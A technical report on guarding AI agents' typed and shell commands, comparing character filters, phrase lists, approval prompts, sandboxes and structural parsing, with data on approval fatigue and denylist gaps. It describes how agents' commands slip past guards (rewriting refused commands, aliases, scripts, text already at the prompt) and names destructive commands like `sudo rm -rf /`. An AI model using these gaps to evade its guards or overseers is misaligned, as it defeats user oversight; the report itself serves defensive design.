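Captain Hook's *command safety*, documentation for a tool that checks agents' commands, describes blocking rules that can include a reason, a hint and a set of tests. One rule stops an agent from overwriting the history of a shared code repository, gives that as the reason, and suggests a safer version of the command. The tests let developers check that editing a rule hasn't changed decisions they wanted to keep.

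A model may still ignore a refusal. Hermes's developers found that when an action failed, Hermes sometimes returned a normal-looking screenshot with the error message, and the model often carried on as if the action had worked. They now leave the screenshot out. To prevent endless attempts, Inspect ends a test run if an agent that runs its own tools gets three rejected responses in a row.

Another response, used by Gradion AI's agent software, is to split a joined command at each pipe, semicolon, `&&` or `||` and ask for approval of each part, so that a harmless first command can't hide a destructive second one. This suits a command tool, which has the whole line, but a typing tool may receive only the second half of a command whose first half is already at the prompt.

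### Five inputs

The next table compares the filter in the pseudocode with a simpler one that applies the terminal rules everywhere. An alarm counts as correct if the text would submit a line in a shell or change what a line does there, even if the command is harmless.

| Input | Target | Filter that checks the target | Filter that checks only characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Terminal | Pass | Pass |
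| `git status` and a newline | Terminal | Refuse (correct refusal) | Refuse (correct refusal) |
| `sort names.txt \| head > top.txt` | Terminal | Refer to a person (correct alarm) | Refer to a person (correct alarm) |
| `example.com/search?q=tea&page=2` | Browser's address bar | Pass | Refer to a person (false alarm) |
| "Buy tea", a newline, "Call Sam" | Text editor | Pass | Refuse (false alarm) |

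The simpler filter raises two false alarms, both over ordinary desktop tasks. An agent that couldn't type a two-line note would be of little use, and its user would probably turn the filter off.

The correct refusal also has a drawback, because `git status` changes nothing and the user may have wanted the result. The filter stops the typing tool from submitting the command regardless of what the command does, but the agent can still run it through the command tool.

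The effect of a web address depends on where the agent types it. In a browser's address bar, the ampersand separates two parts of a search. If an agent types `curl example.com/search?q=tea&page=2` in bash, curl (a program that fetches web pages) runs in the background with an address that ends at "tea". Bash then stores 2 in a variable called `page`. The filter correctly flags this command, although the only damage is that curl fetches the wrong page.

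If the address is in quotation marks, the command works and the alarm is false. The filter could apply bash's rules for quotation marks, but it would also have to account for any quotation the user had opened earlier on the line. Referring the text to a person is a reasonable compromise, because the person can see the whole line.

The better results in the table depend on identifying the target correctly. A browser tab might contain a cloud provider's console, for instance, where the ampersand would again be an operator. A filter that can't tell such tabs from ordinary pages will raise some false alarms or miss some commands.

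### Hermes Agent's list of dangerous phrases

Hermes Agent looks for dangerous phrases instead of individual characters. Nous Research's *Computer Use* guide gives examples of text that the typing action always blocks:

- A command that downloads a script with curl and pipes it into bash, which runs the script before anyone has read it.
- `sudo rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the system with administrator rights.
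- Fork bombs, which start copies of themselves until the computer stops responding.

Hermes also blocks some key combinations, including those for emptying the trash and logging out. Return isn't on the published list of blocked combinations, but it needs approval, as do typing, clicking and scrolling. Hermes sends these requests through the same approval system it uses for dangerous shell commands. It refuses the action if nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled job. Users can approve one action or a group of later ones, or turn the approvals off.

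Hermes has had both layers since its developers first added desktop control. Their commit message lists the blocked phrases, the blocked key combinations and the approval dialog. It also mentions 44 new tests, some of which cover the safety guards. Nous Research's *Macos Computer Use*, the earlier version of the skill for Macs only, gives the same examples of blocked text as the current version, 2.1.0, which also covers Windows and Linux.

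None of the five inputs in the table contains one of these phrases, so Hermes would ask the user about all of them unless an earlier approval covered the action. The phrase list doesn't wrongly flag the web address or the note, but it also doesn't stop the newline after `git status`.

The two kinds of rule catch different commands. `sudo rm -rf /` contains no pipe, redirect or semicolon, so without a newline it would pass the character filter and wait at the prompt for someone to press Enter. A phrase list can stop it before it reaches the prompt. But a phrase list contains only what its developers thought of, and they have to leave out many ordinary commands, because a list that included every command that deletes a file would interrupt people too often. The character filter prevents any command from being submitted in a terminal, including those the developers didn't think of.

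Phrase lists can also block harmless text. An agent helping to write a security guide, for example, may need to type a warning against piping a download into bash. A phrase list that covered every window would probably block the warning even in a text editor, where it is harmless. A filter could apply both kinds of rule in terminals and neither in editors.

Hermes's command tool has longer lists and more careful matching. According to Nous Research's *Security*, it asks for approval before running commands that match patterns such as recursive deletion, a redirect into the system's configuration folder, or a database deletion with no condition. A few commands stay blocked even if the user has turned approvals off. A third-party review of the code, *security audit*, counts 37 dangerous patterns and reports that Hermes applies the NFKC conversion before checking for them.

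Users can add their own rules, and Hermes takes some account of quotation marks when applying them. A rule against `sudo` at the start of a command doesn't match `echo 'sudo -n id'`, which only prints the words, but a broad rule such as `*sudo*` does. The always-on list also blocks any command whose quotation marks Hermes can't parse. This check would be harder to copy in a typing tool, because a string with an unclosed quotation mark may be part of a valid line.

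The model also gets different guidance from the two tools after a refusal. When a command breaks one of the user's rules, the command tool returns an error with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command. For blocked typing, the advice in the skill is to restructure the command or reconsider. The command tool's message is better, because an agent that follows the skill's advice may rewrite the same command in a form that the list doesn't match.

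The skill also tells the model to use the command tool for shell commands instead of typing them in a terminal. This is sound advice, but it is not a check in the software.

### Separate typing and Enter actions

A filter is easier to build if the typing action can't press Enter. Many tools give Enter its own action, but this isn't enough, because typed text can still contain a newline.

Touchpoint, a library that lets agents operate desktop apps, can send Enter through either typed text or a key press. PyPI's *Cross-platform unified accessibility API for AI agents*, the project's own page, lists `type_text` and `press_key` as separate actions. According to Glama's *type_text*, a newline in the text counts as Enter, a tab as the Tab key, and a backspace character deletes the character before it. Glama's *press_key* lists "enter" among the keys that `press_key` can press. A filter for Touchpoint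 therefore has to cover both actions and work out what the line will be after any backspaces.

In the terminal tool tui-mcp, a newline is the normal way to submit a line. Glama's *Send Text* instructs the model to end the text with a newline to press Enter. Another action sends special keys such as arrows.

Terminal-use-mcp further separates typing text from pressing Enter. According to Glama's *terminal.type*, its typing action doesn't add Enter, which the model presses through *terminal.press*. The entry doesn't cover newlines inside the text. Docs.rs' *terminal-use 0.3.0*, the documentation of a command-line program with a similar name, also lists separate commands for typing literal text, pressing keys and using bracketed paste, but literal text can itself include a newline.

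| Tool | How typed text relates to Enter | Separate key action |
|---|---|---|
| Touchpoint | A newline counts as Enter | Yes |
| tui-mcp | A newline at the end presses Enter | Yes, for special keys |
| *terminal send* | The tool presses Enter after the text by default | An option turns Enter off |
| terminal-use-mcp | The tool doesn't add Enter | Yes |
| terminal-use | The tool types literal text | Yes |
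| Hermes Agent | The guide's example types a search, then presses Return | Yes |

To fully separate typing from submitting, the typing action should refuse newlines in terminals, so that only the key action can submit a line. A person could then approve typing freely and review each press of Return. The descriptions of these tools don't include this restriction.

According to Glama's *terminal.paste*, terminal-use-mcp requires the model to set a confirmation option to paste text longer than 2,000 characters. This may prevent an accidental paste of a whole document, but it does little to stop a harmful command from being submitted, since the command and its newline can fit in 20 characters.

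Both designs are in published software, as are Hermes's phrase list and approvals. Inspect's rule for key presses works, but the policy that contains it is an example for developers to adapt. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, recommends limiting how many times an agent may call a typing tool based on xdotool. The limit would slow down an out-of-control agent, but it wouldn't stop the first command, which needs only one call.

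A user in the Antigravity thread recommends that Google fix the commands that never ran by adding a newline to every string sent to the terminal, whether or not the model included one. This would make filtering harder, because a filter would have to treat every piece of typed text as a submission. The agent could also no longer leave a command at the prompt for a person to check.

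## When the characters may be allowed

A filter that blocks every newline in a terminal also blocks the ones the user wants. Developers can justify an exception when a person has approved the exact text and target, the target is known not to be a shell, the user's rules already permit every part of the command, or the machine is isolated and disposable.

| Condition | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
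|---|---|---|
| A person approves the exact text and target | Commands the user doesn't want, and text in the wrong window | Anything the person misreads, or can't see in the line, such as the contents of a script |
| The target is known not to be a shell | Shell commands run by accident | Other programs that act on typed text, and changes of focus |
| The rules permit every part of the line | A harmless first command that hides a harmful second one | Harm from the combination, and redirects |
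| The machine is isolated and disposable | Damage to the user's own files and accounts | Unsaved work on the machine, and anything it can reach over a network |

Most typing meets the second condition, because most of it goes into forms and documents. The exception should cover only named applications, because a window that isn't recognised as a terminal may still be one. It should end when focus leaves those applications.

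Checking the third condition requires the complete line, which a typing tool may not have. A combination of permitted commands can also do something nobody approved. For example, if one command on the list reads files and another sends data to a website, a pipe between them can publish a private file.

Only the fourth condition works without anyone, person or program, having to interpret the text correctly.

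### An approval request for the sort command

Suppose an agent wants to type `sort names.txt | head > top.txt` in a terminal and run it. A good approval request might look like this:

```
Application     Terminal (bash, on this computer)
Folder          /home/sam/queue
At the prompt   nothing
Text to type    sort names.txt | head > top.txt ↵
Enter           once, at the end
Replaces        /home/sam/queue/top.txt (10 lines)

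[Type and run]   [Type without Enter]   [Decline]
```

The folder matters because `top.txt` is a different file in each folder. If the terminal were logged in to a server, the first row would need to name the server. The third row covers text already waiting. If the software can't detect what is there, it should show "unknown" instead of "nothing".

The arrow makes the newline visible. Without it, a person could mistake two commands for one long line that the dialog box has wrapped, or miss a second command below the edge of the box. Docker's *Shell Tool*, the documentation for the command tool in Docker Agent, describes a preview that highlights multi-line commands. If a command contains a short Python script, the preview highlights the script as Python, which helps a reader notice the program inside the command.

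The row about the replaced file takes the most work, because the software has to find the redirect, work out the full path and check whether the file exists. But the redirect is the part of the command that destroys data, and a hurried reader could easily miss a single `>`. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* similarly tells reviewers to check the command, file or destination that a call will act on.

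Some products let the user correct a command instead of declining it. Warp says its command-line agent opens the command for editing when the user presses E. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a "Modify" button. In Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, the user can't edit the command and has to tell the agent what to change. Editing is quicker, but the software should then send the edited command to the model, or the model may continue as if its original command had run.

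Approval should lapse if the text or the target changes. The software can save the approved text along with the window, the folder and the program running in the terminal, then check that they still match just before typing. If the agent has replaced `top.txt` with `names.txt` in the command, it would now overwrite the list it is supposed to sort, so the earlier approval shouldn't count. The same applies if the user has logged in to a server, moved to another folder or typed something at the prompt. The software should also ask again if the contents of `top.txt` have changed, because the user only agreed to lose the old version.

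An exact comparison avoids a common mistake in software that has to interpret consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that lets some dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes, which didn't authorise it to overwrite a shared repository's history. In other cases, the user had approved only a similar action earlier.

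### How command tools treat joined commands

Command tools have the best-documented rules on pipes, semicolons and `&&`. VS Code splits a compound command and compares each part with the user's rules. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the command runs without a prompt only if every part matches a rule set to `true` and none matches a rule set to `false`. A `false` rule overrides even an approval the user gave earlier in the session, but it triggers a prompt rather than blocking the command.

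Docker takes a stricter approach. Docker Agent labels each command as safe, destructive or unknown, and has a list of safe commands such as `ls` and `git status`. It never compares a compound command or a command substitution with that list, even if each part would match on its own. The result then depends on the session's safety mode:

- "Strict" asks about every command.
- "Balanced" runs safe commands and asks about the rest.
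- "Restricted" runs safe commands and refuses the rest without asking, which suits unattended work.
- "Autonomous" runs everything.

The user's own permission rules override the mode.

Microsoft's rule causes fewer interruptions. A developer who has permitted `git status` and `git diff` can let the agent run both on one line, while Docker Agent in balanced mode would ask for approval. But Docker's software only has to detect that a line has several parts, whereas Microsoft's has to identify each part correctly, and Microsoft warns that it may miss some. Docker's rule also guards against harmful combinations, because it never treats a joined command as safe.

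Two other products are less specific about operators. The command-line version of Kiro checks commands against regular expressions, or text patterns. According to Kiro's *Built-in tools*, each pattern has to match the whole command, and Kiro checks the denied patterns first. An allowed pattern for `git status` therefore doesn't cover a longer line that begins with those words. The page gives no separate rule for pipes or semicolons, so users who add wildcards to an allowed pattern should test what it lets through. Full matching helps less with a denylist, because each denied pattern has to account for any text around the command. Users can avoid relying on the denylist by turning on `denyByDefault`, which makes Kiro refuse every command outside the allowlist, except read-only commands if the user has separately allowed them.

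Cursor's *Terminal*, the documentation for the code editor's command tool, doesn't mention operators either. Cursor mainly limits what a command can access instead of checking its text.

Some products have a separate rule for redirects. VS Code asks for the user's approval by default when it detects a write outside the workspace (the folder the user has opened), though this feature is experimental. The *Permissions Reference* for another coding agent describes a simpler rule that requires the user's approval for any bash command with an output redirect.

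The rules lead to different results for the same line.

| Product | What happens to `sort names.txt \| head > top.txt` |
|---|---|
| VS Code, manual permissions | Runs without a prompt if the rules permit `sort` and `head` and the file is in the workspace |
| Docker Agent, balanced mode | Asks, because of the pipe |
| Kiro's command line | Asks, unless an allowed pattern matches the whole line |
| Cursor, sandbox mode | Runs without a prompt if the file is in the workspace |
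| The agent in *Permissions Reference* | Asks, because of the redirect |

VS Code and Cursor would both overwrite last week's `top.txt` without asking for confirmation. That is reasonable if the user can restore the file from version control, but a list kept in an ordinary folder may have no earlier version to restore.

According to Anthropic, its automated reviewer treats a chain joined with `&&` as one action instead of splitting the line, and considers what the whole chain would do. In principle, this catches a harmful pipe between two permitted commands. But the decision then depends on a model's judgment, which is harder to predict than a rule.

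### Input to a program that is already running

A command tool checks a command before running it. An agent may also need to send text to a program that is already running, such as an installer that prompts for a response, and that text doesn't always get the same check.

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.115* (2026), the release notes for 8 April, describes a new tool called `send_to_terminal`, which lets an agent type into background terminals, for example to enter the password for a remote login. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.116* extends the tool to any terminal visible in the editor's panel, including one running an interactive script. An agent can therefore type into a terminal that the user opened.

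Neither set of release notes explains whether the user has to approve this input. But shortly before version 1.115 came out, Microsoft changed the code so that `send_to_terminal` and the ordinary command tool share the same auto-approval logic. Navigara, a site that summarises code changes, lists a change to the automatic approval of terminal commands on 31 March. The same approval rules should therefore apply to a command sent to a waiting shell as to a new one, at least in that version.

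Those rules suit a shell better than other programs. If an installer displays "Delete the old version?", the agent answers `y`, which is not a command. At a Python prompt, the agent types Python code. Checking command names doesn't show what either input would do, so a person who has to approve the input also needs to see the program's prompt.

Warp has separate permissions for starting a command and for typing into one that is already running. By default, its command-line agent may start a shell command without approval when it is confident, but always needs approval to type into a running one. Users can change the latter setting to `ask_on_first_write`, which would presumably let later input through without a prompt. This is convenient for a debugger that needs dozens of short instructions, but risky if the running program is itself a shell, because a harmless first input could be followed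 by one that deletes a folder.

Docker Agent mostly avoids the problem. Each command runs in a new shell that keeps nothing from the previous one, and the tool stops the command after 30 seconds by default. The agent never has to type a password, because a command that waits for one times out unless the user has turned on a feature that asks them for it directly.

### Approval once, for a session or permanently

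An approval can cover one action, a session or all future sessions. It can apply to an exact command, every command that starts the same way, or all commands. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* presents these as two separate choices, specificity and scope. Users have to consider them together, because permanent approval of one exact command may be safer than approval of all commands for an hour.

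One-time approval suits a command that replaces or deletes data, because by next week `top.txt` may contain something worth keeping. It is also the easiest kind of approval to tie to a particular window.

Session approval suits repeated work, such as running the same tests after each change. However, the same command can have a different effect later in the session. The terminal may be in a different folder, or a build command may run instructions from a project file that the agent has edited since the approval. A typing tool should at least end session approval when the user closes the terminal or connects it to another computer.

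Permanent approval is best kept for exact, read-only commands. `git status` followed by a newline is a reasonable candidate. Approving a prefix also approves arguments the user hasn't seen. In VS Code, for example, approving the build command `npm run build` as a prefix covers any arguments after it, but not unrelated commands. OpenAI recommends precise prefixes, such as `cargo test`, over general ones such as `python`, which would cover any Python program.

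Products store these approvals in different places:

- VS Code saves "Always Allow" for future sessions on the same machine, even after a restart. It doesn't copy local approvals to a remote computer, which may hold more valuable files.
- The agent in *Permissions Reference* ties its longest-lasting approvals to the folder where the user gave them.
- Cursor offers "Add to allowlist" after a command fails in its sandbox. A reply in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains that users can't yet choose between session, workspace and global approval in the prompt itself.
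- Warp limits its auto-approve mode to one conversation, but in that conversation the agent runs everything, by default including commands on the user's own denylist. Warp's *Profiles & Permissions* adds that this mode never bypasses denylist rules set by a team's administrators.

A person who is tired of approval prompts may choose whichever option stops them, so the broadest permission shouldn't be the easiest to click. In Copilot sessions in VS Code, the default is "Allow Once", and the broader options are in a menu.

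### How carefully people read approval requests

Approval protects the user only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier article on auto mode put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

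An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

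Anthropic also tested auto mode on the 1,053 commands. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to block each action, instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. The tester caught 6 that the classifier had allowed.

The experiment has some limits. The testers had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also designed the study and used the results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. Still, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss many.

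Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

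People also remove the prompts altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some bash commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad, though it is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI reports that some Codex users, frustrated by prompts, also switch to a mode without restrictions, and that a sizable minority in its internal traffic had written overly broad prefix rules.

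These figures come from command tools, which usually show the complete command. A typing tool that asked about every piece of text and every press of Return would show more prompts, each with less information. By the fiftieth prompt, its user would probably be no more alert than Anthropic's testers. A typing tool should therefore ask only about newlines in terminals and other actions that are hard to undo.

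An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. VS Code also has a mode in which a model judges each call, and Codex has a reviewer called Auto-Review. But these reviewers make mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, an earlier version of its classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, but it missed 17%, or about nine, of a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

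That classifier would also have trouble with a typing tool. To keep prompt injections from influencing it, Anthropic gave it the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of the agent's tools, which on a desktop includes screenshots. If the agent asked to press Return, the classifier would have no screenshot showing the focused window or the command waiting there.

### Sandboxing instead of asking

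If a sandbox lets commands change files in only one folder, the agent can run most pipes and redirects there without asking anyone.

Cursor does this on the user's own computer. By default, its agent's commands run automatically in a sandbox with these limits:

- They can read the file system, but can write only in the workspace and in temporary folders.
- They have no network access unless the user's settings allow it.
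- They can't change the folder that holds Cursor's own configuration, even if an allowlist permits it.

If a sandboxed agent runs `sort names.txt | head > top.txt` in the workspace, the operating system allows it and the user sees no prompt. If the redirect points to a file in the user's documents folder instead, the operating system refuses to open the file. Cursor can then offer to skip the command, run it without the sandbox, or add it to the allowlist. The user has to decide only when a command attempts something the sandbox blocks, which should happen much less often.

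Adding a command to the allowlist in VS Code skips the prompt, but an active sandbox still restricts the command. In Cursor, it also skips the sandbox, so someone who adds `sort` to stop an annoying prompt may be giving up more protection than they realise.

Cursor's sandbox doesn't protect the workspace, so a mistaken redirect can still empty a file there. Commands can also read private files elsewhere on the computer. This is less dangerous while the network is off, because they can't send the data anywhere, but many tasks need a network connection to download software. On Windows, the sandbox runs inside a Linux subsystem. On Linux, it needs kernel version 6.2 or later, and if the kernel doesn't meet the requirements, Cursor goes back to asking for approval.

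Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI still advises users who face too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder the agent often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same exceptions.

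A local sandbox around the command tool gives no reason to allow newlines from a typing tool, which can reach terminals outside it.

According to *Computer Use for agents*, Warp lets its agents operate a desktop only in sandboxed cloud environments, not in a terminal session on the user's own machine. This avoids the problem, so the typing tool can allow newlines and pipes at much lower risk.

The machine should also be disposable, because isolation doesn't protect the agent's own work inside it. Regular snapshots or commits to a separate repository make it easy to recover from a mistaken deletion.

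Even in a sandbox, a developer may give the agent an access key so that it can test an online service, and any command run there can use that key as freely as the developer could. Warp therefore advises users not to give these agents passwords, keys or personal information, and to consider limiting internet access to a list of trusted sites. It also recommends that a person confirm actions with real-world consequences, such as payments, because deleting the sandbox would not reverse them.

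## What the filters cannot catch

A filter on typed text can work as intended and still let a harmful command through, because it checks only the characters in one request, before the shell processes them. The effect of pressing Enter also depends on the programs those characters name, the text already at the prompt, and the shell's settings.

### Harm without a pipe or redirect

The command `cp draft.txt final.txt` overwrites `final.txt`, so if that file holds a week of edits, the command destroys them. A phrase list would probably leave the command out because copying files is so common. A character filter would block the newline that submits the command, but the line contains no pipe, redirect or semicolon, so nothing else would trigger the filter once a user approves the newline or presses Enter.

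Developers originally blocked special characters to solve a different problem, in which a program runs a fixed command and lets an outsider fill in one part, such as the name of a website to look up. The outsider adds a semicolon and a second command. Escaping the semicolon prevents this, because the program only needed a name. *CWE-78*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes this from a second kind of command injection, in which the outsider chooses the whole command and needs no special characters.

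MITRE's *CWE-77*, a general entry on command injection, suggests treating cases like that of an agent typing at a shell prompt as an authorisation problem. On that view, developers first have to decide whether the agent may run commands in a terminal at all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules about applications address that question, but a character filter doesn't.

One of MITRE's remedies for the first kind is to pass a program its arguments as separate items, so that no shell searches them for operators. A command tool can do this by starting `cp` directly with two filenames, but a typing tool can't, because a terminal receives a single stream of characters.

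### How much denylists miss

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured the gaps in denylists people had written for command tools. They collected 1,709 lists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

The researchers couldn't ask each author what a list was for, so they inferred it from the rules. If a list blocked one command that deletes a file, they assumed its author wanted to keep any command from deleting it. They studied seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or ownership.

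Their software, ShellSieve, worked in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a command's documentation and proposed ways to perform one of the operations with that command alone, without pipes or chaining.
2. ShellSieve ran each proposal in a sandbox on test files and checked whether the operation had happened.
3. If it hadn't, the model received the error messages and could revise the proposal, up to five times.
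4. ShellSieve compared the working commands with each denylist.

Chen and Lin found that most lists that blocked one command for an operation missed at least one other command that did the same thing. The share of such lists ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across the seven operations. When they grouped the projects by popularity or by agent, the share stayed above 44% for every operation in every group. Lists from the most popular projects did better on four of the operations, but that group had only 11 projects, so the difference may be due to chance.

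Adding every missing command to a blocklist would take a lot of work. An author would have to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely, 54 to block deletion, and only 3 to block permission changes. These numbers apply to one standard Linux installation, and another computer may have other programs. They are also minimums, because the model may have missed some commands.

The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. At that price, an attacker could easily look for gaps in a list, and a developer could test the list before relying on it.

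The percentages measure how incomplete the lists are, not how often they fail in use. Someone who blocks `rm` may only want to prevent the most likely accident. Chen and Lin assumed an attacker who controls the agent's commands and has read the denylist. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't looking for gaps, so it should run into them less often.

Chen and Lin give two reasons for the gaps: list authors don't know the less common commands, and they deliberately leave out versatile ones that people need for ordinary work. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. This is weaker evidence for the second reason than it looks, because a command with more uses has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended.

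MITRE's *CWE-184*, the entry on incomplete denylists, says that such lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs, and that common attacks may fail while small variations succeed. A developer who sees the filter block five well-known dangerous commands therefore has little evidence that it will block others.

### Text that is already at the prompt

According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, bash reads its input, then breaks it into words and operators. At an interactive prompt, that input is the whole line, but the filter may have checked only the part sent in one request.

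In the earlier `sort` accident, the agent's text contained a pipe and a redirect, which a filter could flag. But if the user has typed `rm` and a space, and the agent types `names.txt` by mistake, the filter finds only an ordinary filename. If the user then presses Enter without looking, Bash deletes the file.

Text at the prompt can also make the agent's text harmless. Suppose the agent types ` | wc -w`, which counts words. If the prompt already contained `echo tea`, the complete line is:

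`echo tea | wc -w`

Bash runs two programs and prints 1, because "tea" is one word. If the prompt contained `echo "tea` and the user later adds the closing quotation mark, the line is:

`echo "tea | wc -w"`

This time bash runs only `echo`, which prints "tea | wc -w". The agent typed the same characters both times. Bash determines whether the pipe is an operator when it splits the line according to its quoting rules, so a filter that has only the agent's request can't predict the result.

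Even with the complete line, a filter would mistake the quoted pipe for an operator if it deleted quotation marks to simplify the text before looking for operators. Bash also removes quotation marks, but only after it has split the line and performed its expansions, according to the Bash Reference Manual's *Quote Removal*.

The line editor is a better place for this check because it holds the whole line. AI Productivity's *How to Lock Down VS Code Terminal Commands* describes a PowerShell script that intercepts Enter and captures the line. The script splits the line at semicolons and lets it run only if every part matches an allowlist. This check covers text from the user and the agent, including commands recalled from the history.

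However, the script only protects shells that have loaded it. If the user logs in to a server from that terminal, the server's shell won't have it. The script also applies the same allowlist to the user's own commands, which would be annoying on a personal computer.

### What the shell changes after the check

Even a filter that checks the complete line does so before bash expands it, and expansion can change which program runs and which files it affects.

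Many developers store the name of their preferred text editor in a variable called `EDITOR`, so the line `$EDITOR notes.txt` opens the notes in that program. A filter that looks up the first word finds only a variable, whose value may differ between terminals. Filename patterns cause a similar problem. The command `rm *.txt` deletes every text file in the current folder, but the line doesn't show how many there are.

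But expansion has limits that help a character filter. The Bash Reference Manual's *Shell Expansions* explains that bash expands a line after splitting it into words and operators, so a pipe that comes from expanding a variable can't connect two commands. If the variable `sep` contains a pipe, `echo tea $sep coffee` prints "tea | coffee". A variable can still supply a program name or filename that a phrase list is meant to catch.

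Aliases, short names that users define for longer commands, are an exception. According to GNU, bash expands aliases in the same step as it splits the line, before parsing it. If a user has made `today` an alias for `date >> log.txt`, typing `today` and pressing Enter adds the date to the file, even though the typed text contains no redirect.

To expand the line, a filter would need the variables and aliases of that particular shell, which may be running on another computer. Their values could also change before anyone presses Enter. Command substitution is harder still, because the filter would have to run the inner command, which it is meant to prevent, to find out what that command will produce.

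In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported that the guards in ten of eleven open-source agents interpreted text differently than the shell did, according to The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026).

### Scripts and other interpreters

A harmful command may not appear on the typed line. A line that starts a script contains only the script's name, and the script may contain hundreds of commands. In Shayegani and colleagues' benchmark, a tidying script with a harmless-sounding name deleted every file in a folder. A filter would have had to open the script to find the deletion.

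Reading the script first would help, but a script can start other scripts or download new ones. It may also be in another language, such as Python, whose functions for deleting files won't match a list of dangerous shell commands.

Hermes Agent partly addresses this by asking for approval when a command passes code directly to an interpreter. By default, a second model assesses the code and can approve it if it's harmless, such as a line of Python that prints "hello". Hermes also has a separate tool for running whole scripts. It doesn't check file operations inside these scripts against its list of dangerous patterns, so when used through a messaging app, it asks for approval of the entire script before running it. The person then has to read a whole program, which takes more time and skill than reading a single command.

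Nous Research says its rules for blocking commands don't fully resolve things such as variables, aliases, functions, renamed programs, scripts and code for other interpreters. It describes the rules as a policy for shell commands, "not a complete shell interpreter", and recommends operating-system permissions and isolation for anyone who needs containment.

In its documentation, Microsoft calls VS Code's terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". VS Code uses its bash parser for zsh, the default shell on Macs, and for the fish shell, so it can miss differences in their syntax. Its detection of file writes is limited, and disguised commands can get past the rules. Microsoft recommends a sandbox or a container where prompt injection is a concern.

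In Copilot sessions, a read-only or sandboxed command may run without a prompt even if it matches a `false` rule, which users write to require approval. This happens when the software approves the command before it evaluates the rule.

### Why filters are still worth having

These limits mostly affect rules that try to judge what a command would do. A rule that blocks every newline in a terminal doesn't need to make that judgment. If an agent types meeting notes into a terminal by mistake, the rule stops it from submitting any line, whether that line contains an alias, a script or a deletion.

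Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* similarly defends rules that block particular commands, saying they protect against "an honest-but-wrong agent" but don't contain a hostile one. The rules reduce accidental damage and give the model a clear signal to stop.

That signal works only if the model obeys it. An honest but mistaken agent that keeps rewriting a refused command can find some of the same gaps an attacker would, so a limit on repeated refusals, like the one in Inspect, helps here too.

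Filters also make risky input visible. MITRE advises developers to use lists of forbidden input only to detect suspicious activity, alongside other protections that accept known good input. If an agent that is supposed to be filling in a form tries to type a disk-formatting command, the user can see from the refusal that something is wrong, stop the task, and look at the web page or email the agent had just read.

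Hermes also takes snapshots of a project before destructive commands such as `rm` and `mv`, if the user turns this on. The user can then undo a harmful command that passed the filter or that somebody approved by mistake. But Hermes only takes a snapshot when it detects a destructive command, so a deletion inside a script might not trigger one.

### Parsing the line instead of matching phrases

Some products parse a command into its parts, much as a shell would, before deciding whether to allow it. This is called structural parsing, and it handles the earlier examples better than a search for characters or phrases:

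- In `echo "tea | wc -w"`, the parser finds one command with one piece of text. The pipe needs no approval.
- In `echo tea | wc -w`, it finds two commands joined by a pipe and can check each of them.
- In `echo "tea`, it finds a quotation that never ends. The software can refuse the line or ask a person, because it can't tell what the finished command will be.

According to Salesforce's documentation, its coding agent Agentforce Vibes distinguishes operators from quoted text that a command only displays. The agent approves a chain joined with `&&` only if every command is on the user's safe list, and it always asks about pipes and redirects.

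LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* describes a two-stage check. First, an analyser that doesn't use a language model parses the command and compares it with a long list of safe combinations of commands and arguments. If the command is definitely safe, it runs. Otherwise, a separate model examines the session record and decides. Both descriptions come from the products' makers, so they explain the design but aren't independent evidence that it works.

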